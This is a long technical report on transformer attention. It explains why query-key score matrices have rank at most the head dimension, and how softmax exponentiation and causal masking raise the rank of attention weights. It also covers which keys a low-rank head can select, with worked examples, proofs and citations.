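# How softmax raises the rank of low-rank attention scores

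## How an attention head computes scores, and why their rank is low

Attention moves information between tokens in a transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model divides its input into, and the model represents each one as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. An attention head uses these vectors to compute a square table of weights with one row and one column per token. The weight in row i and column j sets how much of token j's information reaches token i.

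An attention head computes its table of weights in two steps. It first compares two short vectors, typically of 64 or 128 numbers each, for every pair of tokens, which gives a table of scores. Softmax then turns the scores into weights. Because the vectors are short, the score table has low rank, meaning that most of its rows are mixtures of a few others. The table of weights need not have low rank. How much rank softmax adds, and with what trade-offs, determines which patterns of attention a head with short vectors can form.

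### Queries, keys and scores

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the scoring formula that most heads still use. Take an input of n tokens with vectors x₁ to xₙ. The head has two matrices of learned weights, W_Q and W_K. Multiplying token i's vector by W_Q yields its query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and multiplying token j's vector by W_K yields its key, k_j = W_K x_j. Queries and keys all have the same length d, the head dimension. The score of the pair is their dot product (multiply the two vectors position by position and add up the results), divided by √d:

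S_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

The n-by-n table of these numbers is the score matrix S. Its entries also go by the name of logits.

In the original model, each token vector had 512 numbers, and each layer ran eight heads in parallel with d = 64, so the eight together took about as much computation as one head of full width. Dividing by √d is meant to keep the scores moderate. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products left softmax with gradients too small to learn from. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the table's rank, so S can stand for the table with or without the scaling.

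Softmax works on one row at a time. It exponentiates every score and divides by the row's total:

A_ij = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_i1) + … + exp(S_in))

For example, softmax exponentiates scores of 2, 1 and 0 to get 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, then divides each by their sum, 11.11, to get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights for all tokens form the attention matrix A, which has non-negative entries and rows that each sum to one. The head's output for token i is an average of another set of vectors, called values, weighted by row i of A.

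Most language models add a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Without it, a model in training could attend to the token it has to predict. Implementations set every score with j > i to −∞ before softmax. Since exp(−∞) = 0, every entry of A above the diagonal is zero. Rank is not defined for a table with infinite entries, so S below means the finite table before masking.

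Terminology varies between papers. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "attention scores" and the letter S for the weights after softmax, which this report calls A.

### Exact, numerical and effective rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, because the second row is twice the first. Changing the 4 to 4.001 raises the rank to 2. The two matrices are the same for most purposes, so exact rank alone can mislead.

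Singular values solve this problem by measuring the strength of each part of a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one tables, each a column multiplied by a row. In the standard decomposition, these tables are perpendicular to one another and ordered from strongest to weakest. Their strengths are the singular values, and the number of nonzero singular values is the exact rank. The altered table above has singular values of about 5.0 and 0.0002, so its exact rank is 2, but the second rank-one table contributes almost nothing.

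Numerical rank counts the singular values above a stated fraction of the largest. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) uses "effective rank" to mean the number of singular directions needed to cover a stated share of the sum of squared singular values, such as 90%. The counts can differ widely. For example, a table with 10, 3, 1 and 0.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has those four numbers as its singular values, so its exact rank is 4. Its numerical rank at a threshold of one hundredth of the largest is 3. The squares are 100, 9, 1 and nearly 0, so the first direction alone covers 91% of the total. The effective rank is therefore 1 at 90% and 2 at 99%.

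Some papers start from the head's output. *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention* (2026) defines an approximate rank of A as the lowest rank of any matrix B in which the absolute differences between each row and the corresponding row of A sum to at most ε. Replacing A with such a B changes each output by at most ε if the value vectors have length at most one, so this is perhaps the measure closest to what a head does.

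### Why the score matrix has rank at most d

Stack the queries as the rows of a matrix Q and the keys as the rows of a matrix K. Both are n by d, and apart from the common factor

S = QKᵀ

Row i of S is a weighted sum of the d rows of Kᵀ, with the d entries of q_i as the weights. Since every row of S combines the same d rows of Kᵀ, at most d rows of S can be linearly independent, however many tokens there are. For example, with d = 1, queries of 1, 2 and −1 and keys of 3, 0 and 1 give the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (−3, 0, −1), all multiples of the first. *Contrastive Attention Mitigates Spectral Bias in Spiking Transformers* (Liu, Zhang and Yang, 2026) gives the general bound as rank(S) ≤ min(rank Q, rank K) ≤ d.

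For n = 1024 and d = 64, this is a severe restriction. A matrix of this size can have rank 1024, but S has rank at most 64, a sixteenth of that. At least 960 of its singular values are therefore exactly zero, and all its rows are linear combinations of the same 64 or fewer rows. A matrix of rank 64 has 2nd − d² = 126,976 free parameters, about 12% of the 1,048,576 in an unrestricted matrix of the same size. These fractions shrink as the input gets longer, because n grows and d does not. With d = 128 and 131,072 tokens, the rank of S is at most about one thousandth of full rank.

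The same bound applies to the weights themselves, whatever the input text. Substituting the definitions of query and key gives S_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j (again up to a factor of √d), so the two weight matrices affect the scores only through their product W_QᵀW_K. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "QK circuit" for this product. In the original transformer it is a 512-by-512 matrix of rank at most 64. In a model's first layer, one can also tabulate the score of every token in the vocabulary against every other. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that table has about 2.5 billion entries, but *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) notes that its rank is still bounded by the length of the queries and keys.

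Factoring the scoring matrix this way is a design choice. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) points out that any square matrix of the right size could score pairs of tokens, and that some attention mechanisms before the transformer used one unfactored matrix. The factored form takes less computation but is less expressive. It cannot represent even the plain similarity x · x′ between two token vectors, which requires the scoring matrix to be the identity. Researchers call this limitation the low-rank bottleneck.

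### What position information does to the bound

So far the scores depend only on what the token vectors contain, and a head that is to find the preceding token also needs to know where tokens stand. The original transformer adds a position vector to each token vector before the first layer. This changes the x_i and leaves the derivation alone. Biases, constant vectors that some models add to every query and key, do no harm either: q_i = W_Q x_i + b is still a vector of length d, and Q is still n by d. (Elhage and colleagues fold biases into the weights by giving every token vector an extra entry that always equals one.)

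Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which many current models use, takes more care. It splits each query and key into d/2 pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. Write R_i for the rotation at position i. The score is then

(R_i q_i) · (R_j k_j) = q_iᵀ R_iᵀ R_j k_j = q_iᵀ R_(j−i) k_j

In the first form, R_i q_i depends only on position i and R_j k_j only on position j, so S is still the product of an n-by-d matrix of rotated queries and a d-by-n matrix of rotated keys. Its rank is therefore at most d, even though the last form contains a different matrix for every distance j − i. *CRoPE* (2026) writes the score with the same two separate rotation factors. Software also uses this separation. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), models store the keys already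 rotated, so they rotate each token's key once instead of repeating the rotation for every new query.

RoPE can still raise the rank of S within the bound. Suppose every token had the same query and the same key. Without rotation, every entry of S would be the same number, so S would have rank 1. With rotation, as Cheng and colleagues show, the score becomes a sum of d/2 cosines of the distance i − j. Because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, each cosine adds at most 2 to the rank, and together they can raise it to d.

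A bias added directly to the scores can raise their rank above d, because it never passes through the d-dimensional vectors. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts from each score a penalty m(i − j) proportional to distance. Over the positions that a causal mask leaves open, this penalty is a term in i alone plus a term in j alone, so the rank can exceed d by at most 2. T5 models learn a separate number for each range of distances, which can raise the rank much further. For example, if the number for distance one is 10 and all the others are 0, the bias by itself has rank n − 1, and it already favours the preceding token in every row. The bound rank(S) ≤ d therefore covers heads that get their position information through token vectors or through RoPE.

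### Where the rank can rise

Softmax consists of two operations with very different effects on rank. Write exp[S] for the table that results from exponentiating each entry separately (this is not the matrix exponential, which is a different operation), and D for the diagonal matrix of its row sums. Then, without a mask,

A = D⁻¹ exp[S]

Dividing each row of exp[S] by its sum multiplies the matrix by D⁻¹, which is invertible and so preserves rank. Therefore rank(A) = rank(exp[S]), and any increase in rank must come from the exponential. For example, the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) form a matrix of rank 1, but their exponentials, (1, 1) and (1, 2.72), form a matrix of rank 2. *SMYRF* (2020), which proposed a more efficient form of attention, already observed that A could have full rank where S does not.

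The causal mask is the other possible origin, and it is enough by itself to give A full exact rank. With the mask, A is zero above the diagonal and positive on it, and a triangular matrix with a nonzero diagonal always has full rank. This holds for any scores. If they are all zero, for example, three tokens give the rows (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which are independent. So full exact rank in a language model with a causal mask is not evidence about the effect of softmax.

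Most of the singular values counted in that rank are small, though. The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, which for this running average over 1,024 tokens is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1024, or about 7.5. At most 30 of the 1,024 singular values can therefore exceed one half.

Adding a constant c to every score in a row doesn't change the weights, because it multiplies every exponential in that row by exp(c), which cancels when softmax divides by the row's sum. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Many score matrices therefore give the same A, and one may pick whichever is convenient. Lee subtracts each row's mean and bounds the rank of the result by d + 1. The bound can be tightened to d, because centring a full row is the same as replacing each key by its difference from the average key, and these differences still have length d.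 One of ALiBi's two extra terms is also constant along each row, so it drops out. A constant added to a column does change the weights, because it raises or lowers one key's score for every query. *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention* therefore keeps these constants as a base weight on each key.

### The previous-token pattern

Some trained heads attend almost entirely to the token just before the current one. Elhage and colleagues found a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current or the previous token, and Cheng and colleagues describe previous-token attention as one half of the induction circuit, a pair of heads that lets a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. For five tokens the ideal pattern is

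```
1 0 0 0 0
1 0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 1 0
```

The first token has no predecessor, so it attends to itself. In every other row, the only 1 is one step left of the diagonal. Finite scores never give a weight of exactly zero, so a real head can only approach this table.

The first two rows coincide and the rest are independent, so for n = 1024 the rank is 1023. One singular value is √2 and the other 1,022 all equal 1, so the numerical rank is 1023 for any threshold below 70% of the largest, and the effective rank at 90% is 921. The best rank-64 approximation captures 65 of the 1,024 units of squared singular value, a little over 6%. A head with 64-dimensional keys that used its scores directly as weights could do no better. The mask doesn't close this gap, because it removes only the later tokens, and a token at position 1,000 must still single out one candidate among a thousand.

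## What algebra proves about the rank of an exponentiated matrix

A head with 64-dimensional keys has to turn scores of rank at most 64 into weights of rank about 1,023 to approach the previous-token pattern on 1,024 tokens. Without a mask, the whole increase must come from exponentiating the scores. In exact arithmetic, exponentiation can nearly always produce this increase, even with one-dimensional keys.

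### Powers and polynomials

We start with functions simpler than the exponential. Let S have rank r, and let f[S] be the table we get by applying a function f to each entry of S. If f squares its input, then f[S] is S multiplied by itself entry by entry. This is the Hadamard product S ∘ S, where A ∘ B is the table with entries A_ij B_ij.

The Hadamard product of two rank-one tables has rank at most one, because

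(a_i b_j)(c_i e_j) = (a_i c_i)(b_j e_j)

and the right-hand side is again a number for the row times a number for the column. A table of rank r is a sum of r rank-one tables, and a table of rank s is a sum of s of them. Multiplying the two sums out gives rs rank-one tables, so rank(A ∘ B) ≤ rank(A) · rank(B), an inequality that Guillot, Khare and Rajaratnam (2014), in *Preserving positivity for rank-constrained matrices*, use in their proofs.

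For S ∘ S the inequality gives r², which is too generous, because many of the products coincide. With r = 2, for example, S_ij = a_i b_j + c_i e_j, and its square is

a_i² b_j² + 2 a_i c_i b_j e_j + c_i² e_j²

This is a sum of three rank-one tables, not four. In general, raising every entry to the power k gives one rank-one table for each way of choosing k factors out of r, with repetition and in any order. There are C(r+k−1, k) ways, where C(a, b) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose b things out of a. A polynomial of degree k may contain all the lower powers too. Adding up their counts gives

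rank(f[S]) ≤ C(r+k, k)

*Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank* (Alon, 2009) proves both bounds in a few lines by looking at rows. Every row of S is a weighted sum of the same r basic rows, so every row of f[S] is a weighted sum of the entrywise products of up to k of those basic rows. There are C(r+k, k) such products, however many tokens the input has. In attention, a head that applied f to the dot product of a query and a key could get the same scores from a plain dot product of longer vectors, which list all products of up to k entries of the query and of the key.

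The ceiling rises quickly with the degree:

| Degree of f | Highest possible rank, d = 64 | Highest possible rank, d = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 129 |
| 2 | 2,145 | 8,385 |
| 3 | 47,905 | 366,145 |

For 1,024 tokens, a polynomial of degree two is enough to make the upper bound on rank no longer restrictive at either head dimension, but 131,072 tokens with d = 128 require degree three.

Alon needed the bound to study tables that resemble the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere. Raising each entry to a power leaves the 1s unchanged and shrinks the rest. Take a symmetric table with 1,024 rows whose off-diagonal entries are at most 0.3 in size. Cubing each entry reduces that limit to 0.027, and another of Alon's lemmas shows that the cubed table has rank at least 587. If the original table had rank 14 or less, the cubed table would have rank at most C(16,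 3) = 560, so the original must have rank at least 15. The exponential also widens the ratio between large and small entries, and the cube is a simple model of how sharper contrast can accompany higher rank.

### Why the exponential has no such ceiling

The exponential is the infinite series exp(s) = 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + … . If we cut it off at degree k, we get a polynomial, and the rank is at most C(r+k, k). This ceiling grows without limit as k grows, even for r = 1, where it equals k + 1, so the argument gives no ceiling below n for the full series. That doesn't yet prove that the rank rises, since it could stay low for some other reason.

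Guillot and colleagues close most of this gap. They consider positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric tables of the dot products of n vectors with one another. A score matrix would have this form if every token's query equalled its key. Suppose a function with k continuous derivatives turns every such matrix of rank at most l into a matrix of rank at most k, where l ≥ 2 and k < n − 1. They prove that the function must be a polynomial, and that the values of C(i+l−1, l−1) for the degrees i of its terms must add up to at most k. For l = 2, the sum for the polynomial 1 + x + x² is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which matches Alon's formula. The polynomial bound therefore cannot be improved in general for large enough matrices.

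Since the exponential is not a polynomial, setting k = n − 2 shows that for every n ≥ 3 there is a score matrix of rank at most 2 whose exponential has rank at least n − 1. The same result about exact rank holds for the sine and any other smooth function that is not a polynomial.

The function also doesn't have to be smooth everywhere. For every n, Alon gives a table of rank 2 whose entrywise square roots form a table of full rank. For n = 3, the rows are (3, 4, 5), (4, 5, 6) and (5, 6, 7). Each row is the one before plus (1, 1, 1), so the rank is 2. If the table of square roots were singular, √7 could be written in terms of square roots of smaller whole numbers, which is impossible. But the determinant of the square-root table is only about 0.0002, so it is nearly singular.

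### Rank one is enough

The theorem of Guillot and colleagues guarantees that a suitable table exists. For scores of rank one, we can also say which tables work. Suppose each query is a single number x_i and each key a single number y_j, so S_ij = x_i y_j. Then, for any number of tokens, the table exp(x_i y_j) is invertible exactly when the x_i all differ and the y_j all differ.

The proof counts zeros. If the table were not invertible, some weighted sum of its columns would vanish in every row. In other words, there would be weights c₁ to c_n, not all zero, for which the function

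g(x) = c₁ exp(y₁x) + … + c_n exp(y_n x)

is zero at n different points, x₁ to x_n. But a sum of n exponentials with different rates has at most n − 1 zeros. For n = 1 this is clear, since an exponential is never zero. For larger n, multiply g by exp(−y₁x), which moves none of the zeros and turns the first term into a constant. Differentiating then removes that constant and leaves n − 1 exponentials, which by the previous case have at most n − 2 zeros between them. Since the derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function (Rolle's theorem), g has at most n − 1.

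*The classification of term structure shapes in the two-factor Vasicek model* (2019), a paper on interest rates, treats exponentials with increasing rates as an example of a Descartes system, a family of functions that obeys a version of Descartes' rule of signs. This rule gives the sharper bound that the sum g has no more zeros than the list c₁, …, c_n has sign changes.

If we write z_j for exp(y_j), the entries become z_j raised to the power x_i. When the x_i are 0, 1, 2 and so on, this is the Vandermonde matrix, which is used to fit a polynomial through given points. For other x_i it is called a generalised Vandermonde matrix. *Inequalities, identities, and bounds for divided differences of the exponential function* (2025) uses this substitution to prove that if both lists of numbers are in increasing order, the determinant is positive, and so is the determinant of every smaller square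 matrix obtained by deleting rows and columns. This is a stronger result than invertibility. It also holds when some of the numbers are negative. *Hyperdeterminantal Total Positivity* (2024) handles that case by subtracting one key from all the keys, which only multiplies each row of exponentials by a positive factor.

A case with three tokens is small enough to check by hand. Let the queries be 0, 1 and 2 and the keys 0, ln 2 and 2 ln 2. The exponentiated scores are then 2^(ij) for i, j = 0, 1, 2:

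```
scores / ln 2     exponentials     weights
0  0  0           1  1  1          1/3    1/3    1/3
0  1  2           1  2  4          1/7    2/7    4/7
0  2  4           1  4 16          1/21   4/21  16/21
```

The score matrix has rank one. The matrix of exponentials has determinant 1·(32 − 16) − 1·(16 − 4) + 1·(4 − 2) = 6, so its rank is three. Dividing each row by its sum (3, 7 or 21) reduces the determinant to 6/441, or about 0.014, but leaves the rank at three.

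The middle key still never has the highest score in a row on its own. It ties in the first row and scores below the last key in the other two. No other query would change this, because x_i y_j either rises or falls steadily along the list of keys and is therefore largest at one end. Wong points out that if every row put all its weight on the highest score, rank-one scores would give a table of rank at most 2, leaving aside rows in which every score is equal. A full-rank attention matrix does not imply that every key can be selected, because whether a key can be selected depends on how the key vectors lie relative to one another.

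A full-rank matrix can still be nearly singular. Replacing 2 with 1.01 in the example makes the scores about seventy times smaller. The determinant of the matrix of exponentials stays positive but falls to about two millionths.

When queries and keys have two or more dimensions, having all queries different and all keys different no longer guarantees full rank. If every query lies along one axis and every key along another, all the scores are zero, so every entry of exp[QKᵀ] is one and the matrix has rank one. But the determinant of exp[QKᵀ] is a convergent power series in the entries of Q and K, and it is not zero everywhere, since setting all coordinates but one to zero gives the earlier case of rank-one scores, where the determinant can be nonzero. Such a function is zero only on a set of volume zero, so queries and keys drawn independently from a normal distribution give a full-rank matrix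 with probability one, whatever the head dimension.

### When queries equal keys

If a head used the same vectors as queries and keys, exp[S] would be invertible at any head dimension whenever those vectors all differed. The proof uses the Schur product theorem of 1911, that the Hadamard (entrywise) product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. The entries of two such matrices can be written as dot products, x_i · x_j and w_i · w_j. Their product (x_i · x_j)(w_i · w_j) is also a dot product, between vectors that list all products of an entry of x with an entry of w. The Hadamard product therefore consists of the dot products of one set of vectors with one another, which makes it positive semidefinite.

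If S is positive semidefinite, then every entrywise power of S is therefore positive semidefinite too, as is any sum of these powers with non-negative coefficients. Khare's *Matrix Analysis, Pólya frequency functions, and Preservers of (Total) Positivity* credits the observation about sums to George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. Isaac Schoenberg proved the converse, that only functions given by such sums preserve positive semidefiniteness for matrices of every size, and Walter Rudin later strengthened his result. The exponential preserves it because its coefficients 1/k! are all positive.

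To show that the table of values exp(x_i · x_j) is also invertible, let x₁ to x_n be different vectors, and suppose that some weights c₁ to c_n make the sum of c_i c_j exp(x_i · x_j) over all pairs zero. Expanding the exponential splits this sum into one part for each power k. Each part is the squared length of a vector, so none can be negative, and all must be zero. The entries of the k-th vector are, up to constant factors, the sums Σ c_i m(x_i) for all products m of k coordinates. These sums are therefore zero, so Σ c_i p(x_i) = 0 for every polynomial p. Choose a polynomial that equals 1 at x₁ and 0 at all the other points, which is possible because the points differ. The sum reduces to c₁, so c₁ = 0. The same argument shows that the other weights are zero, so the table is invertible.

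Wong reaches full rank differently, by placing n different points on a unit sphere in at least two dimensions and using their dot products as scores. Each point has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with every other point. Multiplying all scores by a large enough factor makes each exponentiated diagonal entry exceed the sum of the others in its row, and a matrix with that property is invertible. Wong considers the construction somewhat artificial, since it assumes that a computer can handle scores of any size, and doubts that attention layers produce such extreme cases. This objection applies more to the sharpness of the weights than to their exact rank, because exp[S] has full rank for any positive factor as long as the points differ. But the factor determines whether a computer with limited precision could detect that rank, so Wong's doubt about practice still holds.

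Statisticians deliberately raise a matrix's rank by applying a function to each entry. A covariance matrix estimated from a small sample has a rank limited by the sample size, and many methods need an invertible one. Guillot and colleagues describe the entrywise approach as a popular remedy. Trained heads learn separate matrices for queries and keys, so their score matrices are not usually symmetric, and only the weaker statement that failures are exceptional holds for them.

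### Scores whose rank does not rise

The exceptional cases may not be rare in real text, because queries and keys are not random draws. If all scores are equal, so are all their exponentials, and the rank stays at one. Guillot and colleagues note that for this reason no continuous entrywise function can guarantee a rank of at least two.

Repeated tokens are a more common obstacle. In a first layer without position information, two copies of the same word have the same query and the same key, so their rows of exp[S] are identical, and so are their columns. If each word of "to be or not to be" is one token, exp[S] has six rows but only four different ones, so its rank is at most 4. Without a mask, this limit persists through all later layers, because tokens with equal vectors and equal rows of weights receive equal outputs. Position vectors or rotary embedding normally remove the limit by giving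 the two copies different queries and keys. When the scores have rank one, the rank of exp[S] is exactly the number of different queries or the number of different keys, whichever is smaller.

Exponentiation can even lower the rank. Suppose that every score is a number for the row plus a number for the column, S_ij = a_i + b_j. This matrix generally has rank 2, but its exponential has rank 1 because exp(a_i + b_j) = exp(a_i) exp(b_j). For example, the scores (0, ln 2) and (ln 2, 2 ln 2) form a matrix of rank 2, while their exponentials, (1, 2) and (2, 4), form a matrix of rank 1. Softmax turns both rows into (1/3, 2/3). In general, a head with scores of this form can weight some keys more than others, but the weights are the same for every query. Exponentiation can raise the rank only if the scores include an interaction between query and key.

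### The causal mask

None of these exceptions applies under a causal mask. The mask makes A triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which are all positive, and A has full rank whatever the scores. "To be or not to be", for example, gives a matrix of rank 6. When all scores are zero, the determinant is 1/n!, which is 1/6 for three tokens and about 1/3,600,000 for ten.

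The full rank comes mainly from the causal mask, not the exponential. Before division by the row sums, the masked matrix is M ∘ exp[S], where M has 1s on and below the diagonal and 0s above it. M already has rank n, so the inequality for Hadamard products allows the product to have any rank up to n. Masking the raw scores would also give a full-rank matrix, provided that no token's score with itself is zero.

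Jianlin Su (苏剑林) applied the determinant argument to whole architectures in *Why are Current LLMs All Decoder-only Architectures?* (2023), a post on the blog kexue.fm. Decoder-only models, such as the GPT series, apply the causal mask everywhere, while other designs let input tokens attend in both directions. Su reasoned that two-way attention is weakened by the low rank of its scores, whereas causal attention always has full rank and so, in theory, more expressive power. Su's experiments loosely fit this reasoning. Among models of about a billion parameters trained from scratch on the same data, two-way attention over the input brought no advantage and did worse on some tasks. In a smaller model trained to fill in missing words, restricting half of the attention to the forward direction and the other half to the backward direction gave slightly better results than using two-way attention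 throughout.

A reader suggested to Su another explanation for these results, that a triangular mask might help a model keep track of word order. In *FAQ for "Why are modern LLMs all Decoder-only architectures?"* (2023), Su agreed that the mask has this effect even without position encodings and that both causes might contribute, and described the link to rank as a conjecture. The algebra also weakens the premise that two-way attention suffers from low rank. BERT base, a model with two-way attention, has a head dimension of 64 and trains on inputs of up to 512 tokens, so its scores have rank at most 64. Its attention weights have no such limit, as the Vandermonde example shows. If two-way attention does suffer from low rank, the problem must be small singular values, because exact rank need not differ between two-way and masked attention.

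Linear attention weights tokens by the dot products of non-negative vectors, without exponentiating them, and then divides by the row sums. It generally performs worse than softmax attention, which Su had blamed on its low rank. But *Can Attention Mechanisms Really "Focus Attention"?* (December 2023) points out that linear attention has full rank too under a causal mask, so low rank cannot fully explain why it does worse in language models. Su's new explanation was that linear attention has more trouble concentrating its weight on a few tokens.

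Exact rank therefore does not distinguish causal heads. It is 1,024 both for a head that averages all earlier tokens and for one that attends almost entirely to the preceding token. Measures with a tolerance do distinguish them. *The Approximate Rank of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications* (Alon, Lee and colleagues, 2013) studies one such measure, the lowest rank of any matrix that differs from the given one by at most ε in every entry. A stricter measure limits the sum of the absolute differences in each row. Even with that limit set to 0.1, the averaging head needs a rank of less than 90. Row i differs from an earlier row m by a total of 2(1 − m/i), so one row can approximate all those up to about 5% further down.

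We can also look at a part of A that the mask leaves untouched, such as the block formed by the last 512 rows and first 512 columns for an input of 1,024 tokens. Every token in those rows may attend to every token in those columns, so the scores in this block have rank at most d, and any rank above d in the weights must come from the exponential. For the averaging head, the block has rank one. The ideal previous-token pattern also has rank one there, because its only nonzero entry in the block is the weight from token 513 to token 512. Its other 1s lie outside the block, next to the diagonal, where exact rank cannot separate the effect of the exponential from that of the mask.

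## What geometry proves about the patterns low-rank scores can select

In the earlier example with three one-dimensional keys, no query could give the middle key the highest score, even though the weights had full rank. A key's position relative to the others determines whether any query can give it the highest score.

Assume for now that scores can be as large as we like. As we multiply all scores by a growing factor β, the inverse temperature, the weight in each row concentrates on the key with the highest score. Keys that tie for the highest score share the weight equally.

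### Which keys can win

We say a key can win if some query gives it a higher score than every other key. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, so for three points it is the filled triangle between them. A key can win exactly when it lies outside the convex hull of the other keys.

Suppose first that k_j lies inside that hull. Then k_j = Σ c_i k_i, where the c_i are non-negative and sum to one, and for any query q

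q · k_j = Σ c_i (q · k_i)

If k_j lies in the convex hull of the other keys, its score is a weighted average of their scores, so at least one of them is as high. If k_j lies outside the hull, let p be the point of the hull nearest to k_j, and take the query q = k_j − p. No other key can have a score above q · p, because moving from p towards such a key would reach a point of the hull closer to k_j. The score of k_j is q · p + |q|², so it is the highest.

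*Stolen Probability* (2020) proved that interior points cannot win in the output layer of a language model, where the algebra is the same. The model's final vector acts as the query, and each vocabulary word has a fixed vector that acts as its key. A word whose vector lies inside the hull can never be the single most probable next word. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) checks for such words exactly, using linear programming to decide whether any q satisfies (k_i − k_j) · q < 0 for every i other than j. Among 7 language models and 143 translation models, it found such words in only 13, all of them translation models, and most of the words were rare or noise. Those models used vectors with at least 256 dimensions. Attention heads have fewer dimensions and compute new keys for every input, so the result is only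 mildly reassuring about them.

With one-dimensional keys and no mask, at most two keys can ever score higher than all the others, because the hull is an interval and only its endpoints qualify. In two dimensions, every key can do so if the keys lie at different angles on a circle, k_j = (cos θ_j, sin θ_j). When the query equals k_m, the scores are cos(θ_j − θ_m), which is 1 for key m and less for all others. If every token's query equals the key of the token before it, the head selects the previous token in every row. Scores of rank two are therefore enough to approach a pattern of rank 1,023, although β has to be very large because neighbouring keys have nearly equal scores.

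Two dimensions do restrict the order of the keys behind the winner. Grivas and colleagues show that four keys in two dimensions allow only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. Each pair of keys ties along one line through the origin, and the six lines cut the plane of queries into 12 sectors, each with a single ranking. By the same count, 1,024 keys in the plane allow at most 1,047,552 rankings, while the number of conceivable rankings has 2,640 digits. Allowing every ranking of n keys requires at least n − 1 dimensions.

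### How selections raise rank

Wong uses points on a sphere as both queries and keys, and this example shows how selection raises rank. For a score matrix S, let argmax(S) be the matrix with a 1 wherever an entry equals the highest in its row, and 0 elsewhere. Each of Wong's n points scores highest with itself, so argmax(S) is the identity matrix, which has rank n. The scores have rank r if the points span r dimensions, so scores of any rank from 2 to n can produce this identity matrix.

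Wong's proof that softmax can reach rank n for the same values of r makes β large enough for every diagonal weight to exceed the sum of the others in its row. To see why this property, called diagonal dominance, makes a matrix invertible, suppose that Ax = 0 for some nonzero vector x, and let x_i be its largest entry in absolute value. Row i then reads

A_ii x_i = −Σ A_ij x_j, summed over all j other than i

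The right-hand side has absolute value at most (1 − A_ii)|x_i|. Since A_ii is more than one half, this is smaller than the absolute value of the left-hand side, which is a contradiction.

The same argument works for targets off the diagonal. Rows that each put more than half of their weight on a different key are linearly independent. So if every token after the first gives its predecessor more than half of its attention, the attention matrix for 1,024 tokens has rank at least 1,023, with or without a mask.

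Wong's limit of rank 2 for the argmax table of rank-one scores has an exception. A query of exactly zero ties every key, and under Wong's definition that row consists entirely of 1s. With queries 1, 0 and −1 and the same three numbers as keys, we get

```
scores          argmax
 1  0 -1        1  0  0
 0  0  0        1  1  1
-1  0  1        0  0  1
```

The argmax table has determinant 1 and so rank 3. No rank-one score matrix can produce an argmax table of higher rank, because each row marks the largest key, the smallest key or all keys. The middle key is never the only one marked, so the extra rank doesn't let the head select any new single key.

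### Selecting several keys at once

A head may also need to average over several tokens, such as all the words of a name. To spread attention evenly over a set of k keys, a query has to give them all the same score and every other key a lower one. This requires the set to form a face of the convex hull of the keys, such as a corner, an edge or a flat side. A convex body is k-neighborly if every set of k corners forms a face.

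Keys on a circle fail this test even for k = 2. Two neighbouring keys share an edge of the hull, but the line between two keys on opposite sides passes through the interior. Four dimensions are enough to select any pair. If token t has the key (t, t², t³, t⁴), all keys lie on the moment curve. The polynomial −(t − a)²(t − b)² is highest at t = a and t = b and lower everywhere else, so using it as the score selects tokens a and b. Multiplied out, it is a constant plus multiples of t, t², t³ and t⁴. The coefficients of these four powers form the query. We can drop the constant because adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax output.

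For a = 2 and b = 4, the query is (96, −52, 12, −1), and five tokens receive these scores:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 55 | 64 | 63 | 64 | 55 |
| Weight, β = 1 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Weight, β = 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

For k tokens, the polynomial has k factors, each squared, so its degree is 2k and 2k dimensions suffice. The convex hull of points on the moment curve is a cyclic polytope. *Shellability of relative squeezed balls and spheres* (2026) states that in d dimensions this polytope is k-neighborly for k up to d/2, rounded down, wherever the points lie on the curve. A head with 64-dimensional keys can therefore select any 32 tokens from an input of any length, and a head with 128-dimensional keys can select any 64.

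The coordinates can also stay bounded as position grows, unlike powers of t. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) uses the curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos mθ, sin mθ) in 2m dimensions, whose points have an m-neighborly convex hull. The points are all the same distance from the origin, and for m = 1 the curve is the unit circle. Under RoPE, a constant key would trace this curve if the rotation speeds were in the ratio 1 : 2 : … : m. The usual speeds form a geometric sequence instead, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

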